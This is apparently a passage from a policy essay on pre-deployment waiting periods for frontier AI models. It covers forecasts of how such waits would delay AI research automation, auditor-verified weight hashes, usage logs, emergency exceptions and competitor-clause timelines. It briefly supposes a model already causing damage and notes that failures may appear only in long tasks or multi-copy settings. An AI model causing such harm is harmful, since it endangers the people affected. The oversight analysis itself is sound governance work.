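Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives similar estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model, so the two sets of results are not independent.

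Lifland's model also suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial", but he was describing the setback to a company in a close race, which can be large even when the delay doesn't slow the technology much.

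In September Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two, and on these estimates the waiting period would fall well short of that. Lifland considers it a good first step but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. A waiting period in a competitor clause, though, only has to last long enough for someone to check the company's reasoning before the company acts on it.

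### What a company could check while it waits

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how such a period could operate. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days it could then use that version of the model only for safety testing. Changing the weights would change the hash, so the auditor could later confirm that the version in use was the one the developer had registered.

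The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90. More capable models may have problems that short tests miss, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together. This makes it harder to match the wait to the technology, because faster releases favour a shorter wait while harder testing favours a longer one. The developer could continue training during the wait. annawang fears that if training had to stop too, developers would submit fewer versions for testing.

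The proposal includes its own escape clause. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific incident, such as a model already causing damage. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the permission. Unlike the companies' competitor clauses, this exception has a narrow trigger and an outside judge.

The auditor would need records of how staff and AI systems had used the model to check whether a developer secretly used it for other work during the wait, because a hash cannot show this. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its critical AI development work, and it has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The logs and this access could together make a waiting period reasonably easy to verify at Anthropic, but not at a rival that refused to admit evaluators.

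A company that wanted to use a competitor clause could fit a basic check into 60 days. It could give the rival two weeks to correct factual errors and an outside reviewer 30 days to comment, as Anthropic already asks of its reviewers. That would leave the board about two weeks to decide. In 30 days, the reviewer could test a rival's open-weight model directly and examine any evidence the rival supplied, but could not complete lengthy laboratory studies of whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

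The lower safeguard could then expire after 90 days, or when the company released its next major model if that came sooner. By then the original comparison with the rival would probably be out of date. To renew the exception, the company would have to give notice again and provide new evidence. With a 60-day notice period, the company would have to start the renewal only 30 days after the exception took effect, so the reviewer might examine only what had changed. If the company did nothing, the original safeguard would return automatically. This would work for a filter on a hosted model, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.
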